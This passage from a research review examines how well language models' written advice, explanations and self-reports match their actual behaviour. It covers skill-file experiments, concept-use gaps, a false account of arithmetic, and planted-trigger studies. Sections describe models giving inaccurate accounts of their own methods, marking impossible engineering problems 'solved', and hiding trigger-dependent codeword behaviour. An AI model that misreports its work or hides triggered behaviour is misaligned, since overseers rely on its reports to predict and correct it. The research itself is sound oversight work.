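In a further experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote one spreadsheet file from GPT-5.4's logs and another from the logs of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest performer, and all six models read the same two files. The file based on GPT-5.4's attempts raised every reader's score, by amounts ranging from 1.8 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. The file based on Qwen3.5-9B's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. GPT-5.4-mini wrote both files, so the difference between them came from the attempts recorded in the logs.

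### Advice that reads well

Huang and colleagues tested whether reading a skill file is enough to predict whether it will help, which an overseer would like to know before any agent uses it. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of files that different writers had produced for the same reader and domain, and asked which file would lead to better performance. GPT-5.4 knew the domain but saw no results. The researchers randomised the order of the files and took the majority of nine votes on each pair. They used 151 pairs, leaving out any pair whose two files had uplifts within half a point of each other.

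The judge picked the more useful file in 46.4% of the pairs, which is close to chance. When the files' uplifts differed by at least five points, it picked the more useful one only 15.8% of the time.

The published uplifts suggest that the 15.8% figure represents only three correct choices from about 19 pairs of files, nearly all of them about spreadsheets. Many of the pairs share a file, so a single mistaken preference could cause several errors. The judge was also the model that had written the least useful spreadsheet files, and it may favour text that resembles its own. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that the judge could not predict usefulness than that more appealing files are generally worse. Layout was not the explanation either. When the researchers rewrote one spreadsheet file as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist and plain prose, the differences in performance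 were too small to detect.

To find out what the judge was missing, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare 17 pairs with large differences in uplift and identify what the better files had in common. It arrived at seven criteria, and the researchers kept three:

- The file explains the mechanism by which agents fail.
- It gives specific actions that refer to the tools and objects of the task.
- It forbids particular risky actions.

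Each of these three criteria favoured the more useful file in about 65% of comparisons, though two of the rejected criteria did almost as well, at 63%. When the judge scored the files on all three, its accuracy on the 151 pairs rose from 46.4% to 73.8%, and it was right about most of the pairs with large differences.

The 17 pairs are very probably among the 151, since both sets come from the same experiments and the paper describes no separate test set. This overlap cannot explain the whole improvement, because even if the judge got all 17 right, it must also have got roughly 70% of the other 134 right. But those 134 pairs involve the same tasks, writers and readers, and often the same files, so 73.8% probably overstates how accurate the judge would be on files about unfamiliar work.

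In a better test of the criteria, the researchers gave them to the writers and had them produce new files. The new files did better than the originals in all nine combinations of domain and reader, by 1.55 points on average. The researchers also tried a list that GPT-5.4 had produced without seeing any files or results, with criteria such as clarity, completeness, logical structure and a neutral tone. Files written with that list did 0.59 points worse than the originals on average. The effects are small, but they suggest that the qualities people usually look for in a document are a poor guide to whether a skill file will work.

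The researchers used the judge as a stand-in for human readers, whom they did not test. Someone who had watched agents struggle with spreadsheets might well recognise the value of the warning about formulas, but an overseer without that experience could judge the advice by little more than how sensible it sounds.

### What the writer had to work from

In other experiments, effects have ranged from large losses to very large gains, partly because the writers of the instructions had different information. In the current version of SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks in eight fields, expert files raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and agent software from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues also had three of the systems write their own files, which lowered their success rates by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the average loss was only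 1.3 points.

The models that wrote those skill files had no earlier attempts to learn from. In one session, a model read the task and inspected its environment, with instructions to write a skill file but not to solve the task. A model then tried the task in a fresh session with the file. The result therefore concerns advice written before any attempt at the task, not advice distilled from experience.

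The logs also show that some of the loss had little to do with the quality of the advice. Li and colleagues examined 12 attempts by the Codex and Gemini systems and found that the agent never opened the file in ten of them. In the Claude Code runs, writing the file sometimes took effort away from the task. An unopened file should not affect the result, so part of the drop for Codex and Gemini remains unexplained.

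When agents did use the files, confident errors in them could lead to serious mistakes. One file stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without checking and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the ambiguous task may have been as much to blame as the file. Still, as with the false warning about green squares in the game experiments, the reader did not test the claim.

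A model can also write a useful file without learning from graded attempts. In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) let a model search documentation, code and web pages, and refine its files on practice tests it built from what it found. On an earlier set of SkillsBench tasks, these files raised the success rate by 18.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.1 for GPT 5.2, nearly as much as files written by people. When the same models wrote files in one pass from general knowledge, the success rate fell by 1.6 points for Opus and rose by 7.2 for GPT. Much of the benefit probably came from information the model had looked up. An overseer who saw only the finished file and its uplift could easily mistake that information for lessons learned through long practice.

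*Trace2Skill* (2026), by Ni, Liu and colleagues, drew its instructions from both logs and the correct answers. For each failed spreadsheet attempt, an analyst program opened the agent's output, compared it with the right answer and tested a possible fix. It discarded failures it could not explain. A merging step then favoured lessons that recurred across many attempts, as in Huang and colleagues' procedure.

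The largest gain that Ni and colleagues report is 57.65 points. Qwen3.5-35B wrote a file of instructions from its attempts at spreadsheet tasks, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, used the file to answer questions about tables from Wikipedia. The larger model scored 81.4%, up from 23.7% with a file written from general knowledge. It scored 21.5% with no file and 74.7% with a human-written spreadsheet file. On the spreadsheet tasks themselves, the new file changed the larger model's three scores by +1.0, −7.7 and +1.0 points.

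The larger model could probably already answer questions about tables but was held back by something about handling the files. Both the human-written file and the new one apparently removed that obstacle. The larger model is unlikely to have learned how to answer such questions from the smaller model's experience, which barely helped with spreadsheets. The result is useful to anyone who wants the larger model to work well, but it is weak evidence that the smaller model understood tables better.

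### Practising while writing

The procedures described so far separate attempting tasks from writing the file. In *Socratic Skill Learning* (2026), by Zhu, Li and colleagues, a model writes its file while practising on one example task, and a stronger model watches. After every ten actions, the stronger model can question an assumption, suggest a check or stay silent. Only the practising model can act on the task or edit the file.

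The researchers then gave the finished file to fresh copies of the weaker model, which worked on 155 new tasks from 22 families. Counting every family equally, the weaker model passed an average of 72.3% of checks without a file and 80.1% with one written under this guidance. The average was 80.5% when the stronger model commented mainly on unresolved questions, and 76.1% with an adapted version of the Trace2Skill method.

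The score was only 72.8% when the stronger model practised and wrote the file alone, and 74.8% when it gave guidance after the weaker model had finished its work. Guidance during practice also gave better results with two other pairs of models, though by smaller margins and with a single run each. The stronger model's knowledge evidently helped, but mainly when the weaker model could try the advice and adapt it.

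In one example, which involved finding errors in financial reports, the stronger model suggested recalculating reported values from other entries. The learner's first version of this check flagged four figures when only one was wrong. After seeing the result, it replaced the general arithmetic with specific accounting relations and isolated the error. If it had copied the suggestion into its file unchanged, the advice would have seemed just as reasonable but worked much less well. The final file also combined the knowledge of both models, so the improvement it produced could not be credited to the learner alone.

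### Testing files before keeping them

Developers can also improve results by discarding files that do not help. Ma and colleagues' system writes a series of drafts and tests the agent on the same tasks with and without each one. It keeps the draft with the largest net gain, counted as the tasks it fixes minus the tasks it breaks. If that gain is below a set minimum, the agent works without a file. On new tasks, scores improved in 50 of 80 combinations of model and task set, stayed the same in 25 and fell in 5. Scores fell less often than in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from the filter, because a rejected file counts as no change.

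The drafts did not improve steadily with revision. By the eighth round, the latest draft lowered performance by an average of 3.1 points, while the best draft so far raised it by 8.1. The 8.1 is somewhat inflated, because the system picked the best draft using the same tasks on which the gain was measured. Even so, the gap shows that a model can revise its advice repeatedly, with feedback on what went wrong, and still end up with worse advice than it had before.

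Ma and colleagues also gave each model files that other models had written. In 70% of 120 such tests, the model did at least as well with the file as without one, again counting rejected files as no change, and in 42% it gained more than five points. On household tasks, the most useful files on average came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model. Like the spreadsheet results, this suggests that a model that performs tasks poorly can still write useful files for others.

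In some settings, agents may have little need for written lessons. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 15 hacking challenges. The agent succeeded 77.8% of the time with almost no documentation, 82.2% with lessons from earlier sessions and 86.7% with everything available. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). The 95% interval for the gain from full documentation runs from −6.8 to 24.6 points, so the data also fit an effect as large as the one for expert files in SkillsBench.

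Chacko and colleagues suggest that the agent's tools supplied the lessons during the task. A tool that immediately returns a precise result lets an agent correct a mistake without having read about it. They acknowledge that the agent may instead have had little room to improve, because it already succeeded nearly four times out of five. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

They also describe a possible case of a false lesson. One challenge required the agent to work out a secret from how long a program took to respond. Notes from earlier sessions steered it towards symbolic execution, a way of analysing a program's possible paths that does not suit such attacks. The agent succeeded once in three tries with all the documentation and twice with only the attack templates. Three tries are too few to show that the notes did harm, but a lesson that is true of the attempts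 that produced it can clearly mislead elsewhere.

### Uplift as evidence about the writer

A model's ability to write a useful file from its own attempts doesn't necessarily show that it has special knowledge of how it works. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, human reports should be more accurate than an observer's. Huang and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison, because several models wrote files from the same logs.

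In 25 of the combinations, the writer and the reader were the same model. The reader's score rose in 19, fell in five and did not change in one, with an average gain of 2.4 points. Files that the other four models wrote from the same logs raised these readers' scores by an average of 2.6 points. The models therefore had no overall advantage in drawing lessons from their own attempts. The useful information seems to have been in the logs, where any sufficiently capable model could find it.

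When a model improves with its own skill file, that also means it was not reliably doing what the file recommends. If GPT-5.4 had always followed its own spreadsheet advice, adding that advice to its instructions should have made little difference. An overseer should therefore be careful about treating a skill file as a description of how the model that wrote it behaves, especially when the model works without the file.

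Uplift is more direct evidence that the writer can find what matters in a body of material and put it in a form that a particular reader can use. This narrower ability is valuable, but a model can have it without being good at the task. Low uplift is likewise weak evidence that the writer performs badly, as GPT-5.4's spreadsheet results show. A specific warning, such as the one about formulas, suggests that some agent met the problem or that somebody had documented it. An overseer would need to know which logs, answers and outside sources the writer had seen, and what other writers produced from the same material, before crediting it with the discovery.

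Uplift can be stronger evidence about the model that reads the instructions. GPT-5.4's score on the spreadsheet tasks rose from 37.2% to 51.8% after it read a file of at most 3,000 characters, with no further training. It must already have been able to do most of what the newly solved tasks required, so its score without the file understated its competence.

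## Tests that compare explaining with doing

The skill-file experiments mostly compared models with one another. A more direct test has one model explain an idea or method and then use it. Some models give a correct explanation but then do the task badly, and others do a task well but explain it wrongly.

### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, though it recognised this when asked. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

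"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model had to define the concepts and then use them in three ways. In classification, it judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it produced an instance under constraints, such as a game in which only certain players have a dominant strategy. In editing, it changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

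The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. The paper doubles its failure rates for classification so that guessing counts as 100%, but the table shows the rates before doubling, so a model that guessed would get 50% wrong.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
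|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Each model generated only one instance per concept, so standard errors in that column are about nine points and small differences between models there mean little. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, did no better overall than the others.

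A model could fail in this way because it has a slightly wrong idea of a concept and applies it consistently. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, each did so about 2% of the time. Inconsistency may therefore explain many of the failures in some models, but it explains few of DeepSeek-R1's, because that model rarely contradicted itself and still got half of the editing tasks wrong.

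### When a human exam is valid for a model

Developers often test models with exams written for people, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain when this is justified. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a good examiner chooses questions that expose each misunderstanding.

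The argument can be stated formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or an invalid use. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and F<sub>h</sub> the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions is a "keystone" if the only interpretation in F<sub>h</sub> that gets all of them right is *f*\*. Now let F<sub>l</sub> be the set of interpretations that language models might hold. The same questions are a valid test for models if F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub>, that is, if models go wrong only as people do. (It would be enough for F<sub>l</sub> to lie inside F<sub>h</sub>, since having fewer ways to go wrong cannot make the exam less reliable.)

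Suppose people misunderstand the haiku in only two ways. Some think its lines have five, eight and five syllables, and others think any three-line poem about nature is a haiku. Asking for a definition exposes both mistakes, so that one question is enough to test people's understanding. But a model might correctly give the pattern as five, seven and five, and then accept poems with eight syllables in the middle line. That interpretation is outside F<sub>h</sub>, so the question wasn't designed to detect it.

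The premise about people is the weakest. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. The post understates the models' error rates in generation and editing, because it halves them to undo a doubling that the paper had not applied to those rates, but its objection about the missing comparison is valid. Mancoridis and colleagues instead give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than a measured human error rate.

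To address the concern that one definition is too short a test, the researchers ran a simulation in which a model passed only if it also classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it could answer ten more questions of that kind. The longer test improved the result only modestly.

Exam scores still have some use under this argument. A model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should do about as well on other questions from the same source. Inferring from its score how well it will do other kinds of work requires the extra premise.

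Definitions were especially poor evidence in this experiment because nearly all of them were correct, whether or not the model could use the concept. This is probably because a model's training data contains many definitions, just as it contains many descriptions of the database repair that every manual covers.

Some of the literary failures may have had little to do with the concepts, because rhymes and syllables depend on sound and spelling, which models cannot access directly. The same limitation makes it hard for them to count the letters in "strawberry". But it cannot explain all the failures, because the models also failed in game theory and the psychology of bias.

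### Naming a strategy and carrying it out

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on a simulated market. In one version of the questions, two cafés compete for tourists spread evenly over a square kilometre, and each tourist goes wherever the price plus the nuisance of walking is lowest. Three of the eight questions required the model to work backwards from market data, for example to infer a rival's costs from its prices. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded these answers on whether they identified the right principle and applied it correctly. "Carrying out" a strategy here means completing the analysis, not running a café.

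GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 of its 27 answers (29.6%) and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, identified it in 10 of 27 (37.0%) and applied it correctly in 5 (18.5%).

Singh also tried a prompt that told the models to state their principles and derive predictions before deciding. With it, GPT-5-mini's rates of correct principles and correct applications were both 25.9%, or 7 of 27 answers. Singh describes this as fully closing the gap, which is too generous. Correct applications rose from five to seven, but correct principles fell from ten to seven. The published results also still list a gap in four answers (14.8%). Apparently, these four named the right principle without applying it, and four others applied it without naming it, so the totals matched. The prompt hardly helped GPT-4.1-mini, which applied the principle correctly once.

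The same split appeared in a question about whether tourists' dislike of walking grew with distance or with its square. GPT-5-mini tended to make the right comparison in the sales figures and then choose the wrong answer. It averaged 5.89 out of 10 for reasoning and 3.56 for its conclusions. Both models are small and come from a single company, and the questions cover one narrow area of economics, so the size of the gap may differ for other models or subjects.

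### Recognising a belief and using it

A larger gap appears in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. One test uses a short story about a can of Pringles that contains mouldy chips. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to choose between two answers to each of three questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, what she will do next, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

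Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave 1,147 such stories to three models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 99.4% of the questions about awareness correctly. It scored 28.9% on predicting behaviour and 26.2% on judging it, or 27.5% on the two combined. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the answer that would fit if Mary knew about the mould, even though a copy of the same model had correctly said that she did not.

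Two simple methods closed some of this gap. In the first, the researchers asked the model whether the character knew, then included its answer in the prompt for the next question. This reminder raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. In the second, they trained the model for a few more steps on an answered question about a similar story, then undid that training before the next test. This raised the score to 37.1% alone and to 69.7% with the reminder. So the model could often predict Mary's behaviour correctly once the prompt included its own answer about what she knew.

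Scores for judging behaviour were harder to improve. A solved example in the prompt raised Llama's prediction score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score to 14.0%. With the reminder and the extra training together, its score on both kinds of question reached 51.7%. This closed about a third of the original 72-point gap but was hardly better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B began at 3.1% on judgement, and solved examples from other kinds of story helped most, raising its score to 42.2%.

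The gap also depends on the test. On these stories, the smallest gap among the three models was 21 points. On a second set of stories, with more characters and events, the gaps ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On a third, which follows people's beliefs as they change over five scenes, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did better at reasoning about the changes than at identifying the beliefs. Llama scored only 22.0% overall on that test even when given a correct table of everyone's mental states, so its errors didn't come only from lacking that information.

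All three models have 20 billion parameters or fewer, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way. In an earlier test with the Pringles stories, GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly 49.5% of the time, and 82.8% with a reminder. An overseer can infer from these recoveries that a model's failure to use knowledge is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, and that its ability to state the knowledge correctly is weak evidence that it will use it without help.

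### Impossible designs and the strongest current models

Most of these results concern small or older models. The closest test of recent, more capable models uses engineering problems. In October 2026, Yang and Wang gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of which were physically impossible (*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*). In one problem, the beam would collapse at 1.701 times a reference load, but the specified load was 2.211 times the reference, about 30% above the collapse load. Three of the four requested quantities did not depend on the specified load. The fourth, the bending moment left in the beam after loading and unloading, had no valid value because the beam would have collapsed. A model could reject the problem by answering "cannot solve" or by withholding the fourth value.

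Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit but still gave a value for the bending moment and marked the problem "solved". The table compares how well the models calculated a limit, in a separate test, with how often they rejected designs that exceeded it.

| Model | Limits calculated precisely enough (of 10) | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
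| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 9 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 2 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The first three models rejected every impossible design here and no possible ones. On a further set, which included designs only 0.01% beyond the limit, they missed one in total. Poor arithmetic cannot explain the other three models' large misses, because some beams exceeded the limit by hundreds of times the models' typical error in calculating it.

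The wording of the task explains part of the gap. A single status had to cover all four quantities, and a model might reasonably call a problem solved when three of its answers are valid. The task also didn't specify which of two beam sections determined the strength at a support. For 29 of the 74 wrongly accepted designs, the answers relied on a changed assumption that made the design possible, such as using the stronger section. But when the researchers stated the rule, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of the 20 impossible beams, and 13 of the 16 replies that accepted a beam also said it was infeasible.

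Yang and Wang then asked about new designs in two ways. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design they received and no possible ones. When asked for full answers, they had accepted some of the same impossible designs. These models could judge whether a design was possible but did not reliably do so as part of a larger task. The success of the newest models suggests that this gap can disappear within about one generation of models. It does not show that they would also pass the haiku or Mary's shopping tests, which measure something different.

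### Misunderstanding the test

A model may also fail because it misunderstood the task. In the *n*-back task, which psychologists use to study working memory, letters appear one at a time and the participant compares each with the letter *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, someone who sees k, a, k should report a match. Earlier researchers found that GPT-3.5 did badly at 2-back and 3-back, and concluded that its working memory held about three items.

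*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) examined which letters the models had compared. Qwen 1.5 14B found the right letter every time in the 1-back task but only 9% of the time in the 2-back task, where it nearly always used the letter one place back. It was doing the 1-back task well despite the 2-back instructions, and even short practice rounds with immediate corrections did not fix this. Gemma 2 27B began with the correct task but drifted to 1-back about halfway through. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the models, scored 99% at 2-back.

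A model that scores low in the tests of concepts or markets could likewise have the ability but have applied it to the wrong question. This reply supports the claim that the model is competent more than it helps the overseer. A model that keeps misreading a clear instruction will produce wrong work whatever its underlying ability, and its correct definition of a concept won't warn the overseer of this.

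### A correct sum with a false explanation

A model can also do a task well but describe its method wrongly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024. The model correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carry the 1, and then add the tens and the carried 1 (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

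Anthropic's researchers had traced the computation by identifying internal features that respond to recognisable properties of the numbers and following how these features affect one another. They found two parallel paths, neither of which carried a 1. One roughly estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a number near 92. The other worked out only that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95. Because such numbers are ten apart, the estimate only has to fall within five of the true sum for the two paths together to give the right answer.

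The difference would matter to someone trying to predict mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and this can happen only when the ones digits add up to ten or more. A bad estimate could make the answer ten too high or ten too low, whether or not the sum involves a carry.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without any such guide.

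The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and some of what it shows may be a product of the tools. It is also slow, taking a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words. However, there is independent evidence that models do not add as schools teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examined three other mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, a kind of spiral. The paper proposes that they add two numbers by combining their positions on it, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Researchers can check explanations with less effort than tracing requires by planting a rule in a model, and in these tests too, they have found models that follow rules the models cannot list.

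Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model. Anthropic has since found evidence of some introspective awareness in newer Claude models, but describes it as highly unreliable and limited in scope.

### What the question was asking for

Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 may have been a fair answer to "How did you get that?", which is often a request for a reason to believe the result. Someone who had added 60 and subtracted 1 might also explain the sum by carrying, because the listener can check each step. As a reason to believe the result, Claude's explanation is correct, and it is good evidence that the model knows the school method. It is still a false description of what the model had just done, and an overseer needs a true one to predict where the method will fail.

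The description may be closer to the truth when a model writes out its steps before answering. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied sums of up to six digits in Olmo-3-7B, a small open model whose developers have published versions from successive stages of its training. The final version, which had also been trained with rewards for correct answers, was 6.2 points more accurate when it wrote out its working than when it gave only the answer. The earlier versions also did better when they finished a sum from the final version's working than when they finished one from text written by either earlier version.

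To test whether the statements about carrying mattered, Dalton blocked the model from using particular parts of its text as it continued. In the final version, blocking a statement about a carry changed later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen text did, so these statements were evidently part of the calculation. The previous version was about as sensitive to them but showed no comparable gain in accuracy, so a model can rely on its written steps without benefiting much from them.

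Dalton could also read the carries from the model's internal activity, but changing that activity rarely produced the predicted answer. In 64 pairs of sums, one method of swapping the internal carry did so 12.5% of the time in the final version, and another never did. The model may store carries in a more complicated form than these methods assume, or may not use the stored information. The written steps are therefore better evidence of how the model adds in writing than of what happens inside it. An explanation given only after the answer, like Claude's, is weaker evidence of either.

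## Experiments that plant a rule and ask the model to state it

Anthropic's researchers could tell that Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong only because they had traced the computation. For most behaviour, nobody knows the correct account. Researchers can get round this by planting a behaviour, which means training a model to follow a rule, preference or habit they chose. The training examples show the behaviour without naming it. Then, in a new conversation without those examples, the researchers ask the model what it does.

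This design rules out textbook knowledge and the model's own earlier answers as sources of a correct report. Researchers must still check that the model learned the behaviour, because otherwise it has nothing to report. They must also ask the same questions of a copy that wasn't trained on the rule, since it may give the right answer by chance or because of an existing tendency.

### Hidden rules and hidden cities

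The first results were discouraging. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 to label strings of five words as true or false by a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". They also tested it on altered strings, with the key word misspelled or translated, for example, to check that it was following the intended rule and not a similar one. On ten kinds of rule, the model labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. When it had to state the rule in its own words, it got none of 200 right. Even after further training on correct explanations, it never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten kinds.

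GPT-3 did a little better when it only had to choose between two statements of the rule, but before the extra training it beat chance on only about half of the kinds of rule. These conditions were easy because the model had labelled examples in its prompt when it answered. GPT-4 learned from such examples without fine-tuning and stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three kinds it applied best.

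*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested a model without showing it the training examples in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled place, so no single distance revealed which city it was. When later asked which city the label stood for, the model named the right one, for example Paris, 56% of the time.

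The researchers trained other models on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. From the probabilities the models gave to each answer, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many examples. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 training examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. This suggests that the models worked out the answers during training rather than recalling examples when asked.

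The ability was unreliable. Models could write the definitions of simple functions after seeing only inputs and outputs, but often failed on more complicated ones. They also did poorly when the data mixed two functions without naming either. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both. These reports were mostly about cities, coins and functions rather than the model itself, which is what an overseer wants to know about.

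### A taste for risk and a secret word

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a model's own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take a guaranteed $50 or a 50% probability of winning $100. The right answer was always the riskier option in one version of the data and always the safer option in the other. They kept words such as "risk" and "chance" out of the questions.

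The researchers then asked each model to describe its attitude to risk in one word. The model trained on risky choices answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The model trained on safe choices answered "cautious" every time. GPT-4o without this training gave varied answers, most often "balanced" or "cautious".

The experiment used seven kinds of question, some of which asked for a rating from 0 to 100. An indirect one stated that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked about photosynthesis. Across five training runs, the risk-trained models consistently reported more appetite for risk than the safety-trained ones. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, and so did models with other planted preferences, such as collecting as many or as few apples as possible.

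In one control, the risk-trained model also described other people as risk-seeking, including an invented friend called Lucy, though less strongly than it described itself. The training had apparently made risk more prominent in general. Betley and colleagues then added questions about six other people, with ordinary answers, to the training data. This almost eliminated the effect on the model's descriptions of other people, even those who did not appear in the training data, and hardly changed its description of itself.

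They also planted a more complicated goal using a game called Make Me Say, in which one player tries to get the other to say a codeword, such as "bark", without saying it first or giving away the plan. They trained GPT-4o on successful games that stopped just before the other player said the word, so the codeword never appeared. Afterwards it could pick the codeword from a list of 100 words, or define it, more than 90% of the time. It did less well on questions about the goal of the game, but still clearly better than GPT-4o without this training.

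In a variation, the training data also contained an invented character called Quanta-Lingua, who had a different codeword. The models reported Quanta-Lingua's codeword and goal about as well as their own. On one question they seemed to learn more easily about the character than about themselves, perhaps because what they had already learned about themselves was hard to change. The models could therefore distinguish themselves from the character, but they may have learned about "you" the same way they learn about anyone else in their training data.

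### Behaviour that appears only under a trigger

Ordinary testing can easily miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances, so a model's report of such a behaviour would be especially valuable. Betley and colleagues trained models to aim for the codeword "bark" when the user mentioned a region code beginning with 392, and for "ring" when it began with 718. They trained control models on the same kinds of message, but with no connection between the code and the codeword. They then asked both groups of models whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message.

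The models with a trigger gave "yes" a probability of 95%, and the control models gave it 75%. The difference is real, but a "yes" from a single model is weak evidence that it has a trigger, because the likelihood ratio is only 95/75, or about 1.27. If an overseer initially thought there was a 50% chance that a model had a trigger, a "yes" would raise that probability to 56%. A "no" would be more informative and would lower it to about 17%.

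In an expanded version of the study, Betley and colleagues found a significant difference between triggered and control models in four of five settings. The models could often recognise the right trigger in a list but could not name it when asked an open-ended question. The researchers suspect the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model that has learned to go from A to B to fail at going from B to A. In training, the trigger came before the behaviour, whereas the question named the behaviour and asked for the trigger. When the researchers included some training examples in the reverse order, models could name their triggers. Both methods are of little use to an overseer who doesn't know the trigger, because the list and the reversed examples have to include it.

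### Putting numbers on a preference

"Bold" is a vague description, and a model could use it without knowing much about how it makes decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for numbers instead. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind, such as flats, refrigerators or vacuum systems. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

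In the experiment, Jason Bourne chooses between central vacuum systems. The following example uses invented numbers and only three attributes.

| | Suction (air watts) | Noise (decibels) | Hose (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 600 | 70 | 45 |
| System B | 900 | 65 | 30 |
| Possible range | 400–1,000 | 50–75 | 20–50 |
| A minus B, as a share of the range | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bourne's weight | −60 | 20 | −100 |

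Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives 30 + 4 − 50 = −16. The total is negative, so Bourne chooses system B. He likes weak suction and short hoses, which a model could not guess from what most people want.

After training, the model makes new choices for Bourne, and the researchers infer the weights it is using. They do this with logistic regression, which assumes that

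P(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>d<sub>3</sub>)</sup>)

where P(A) is the probability of choosing A, each d is a difference from the fourth row of the table, and each w is an unknown weight. The regression finds the weights that best fit the choices. In separate conversations, the model states how heavily it weighs each attribute, and the researchers compare the two sets of numbers.

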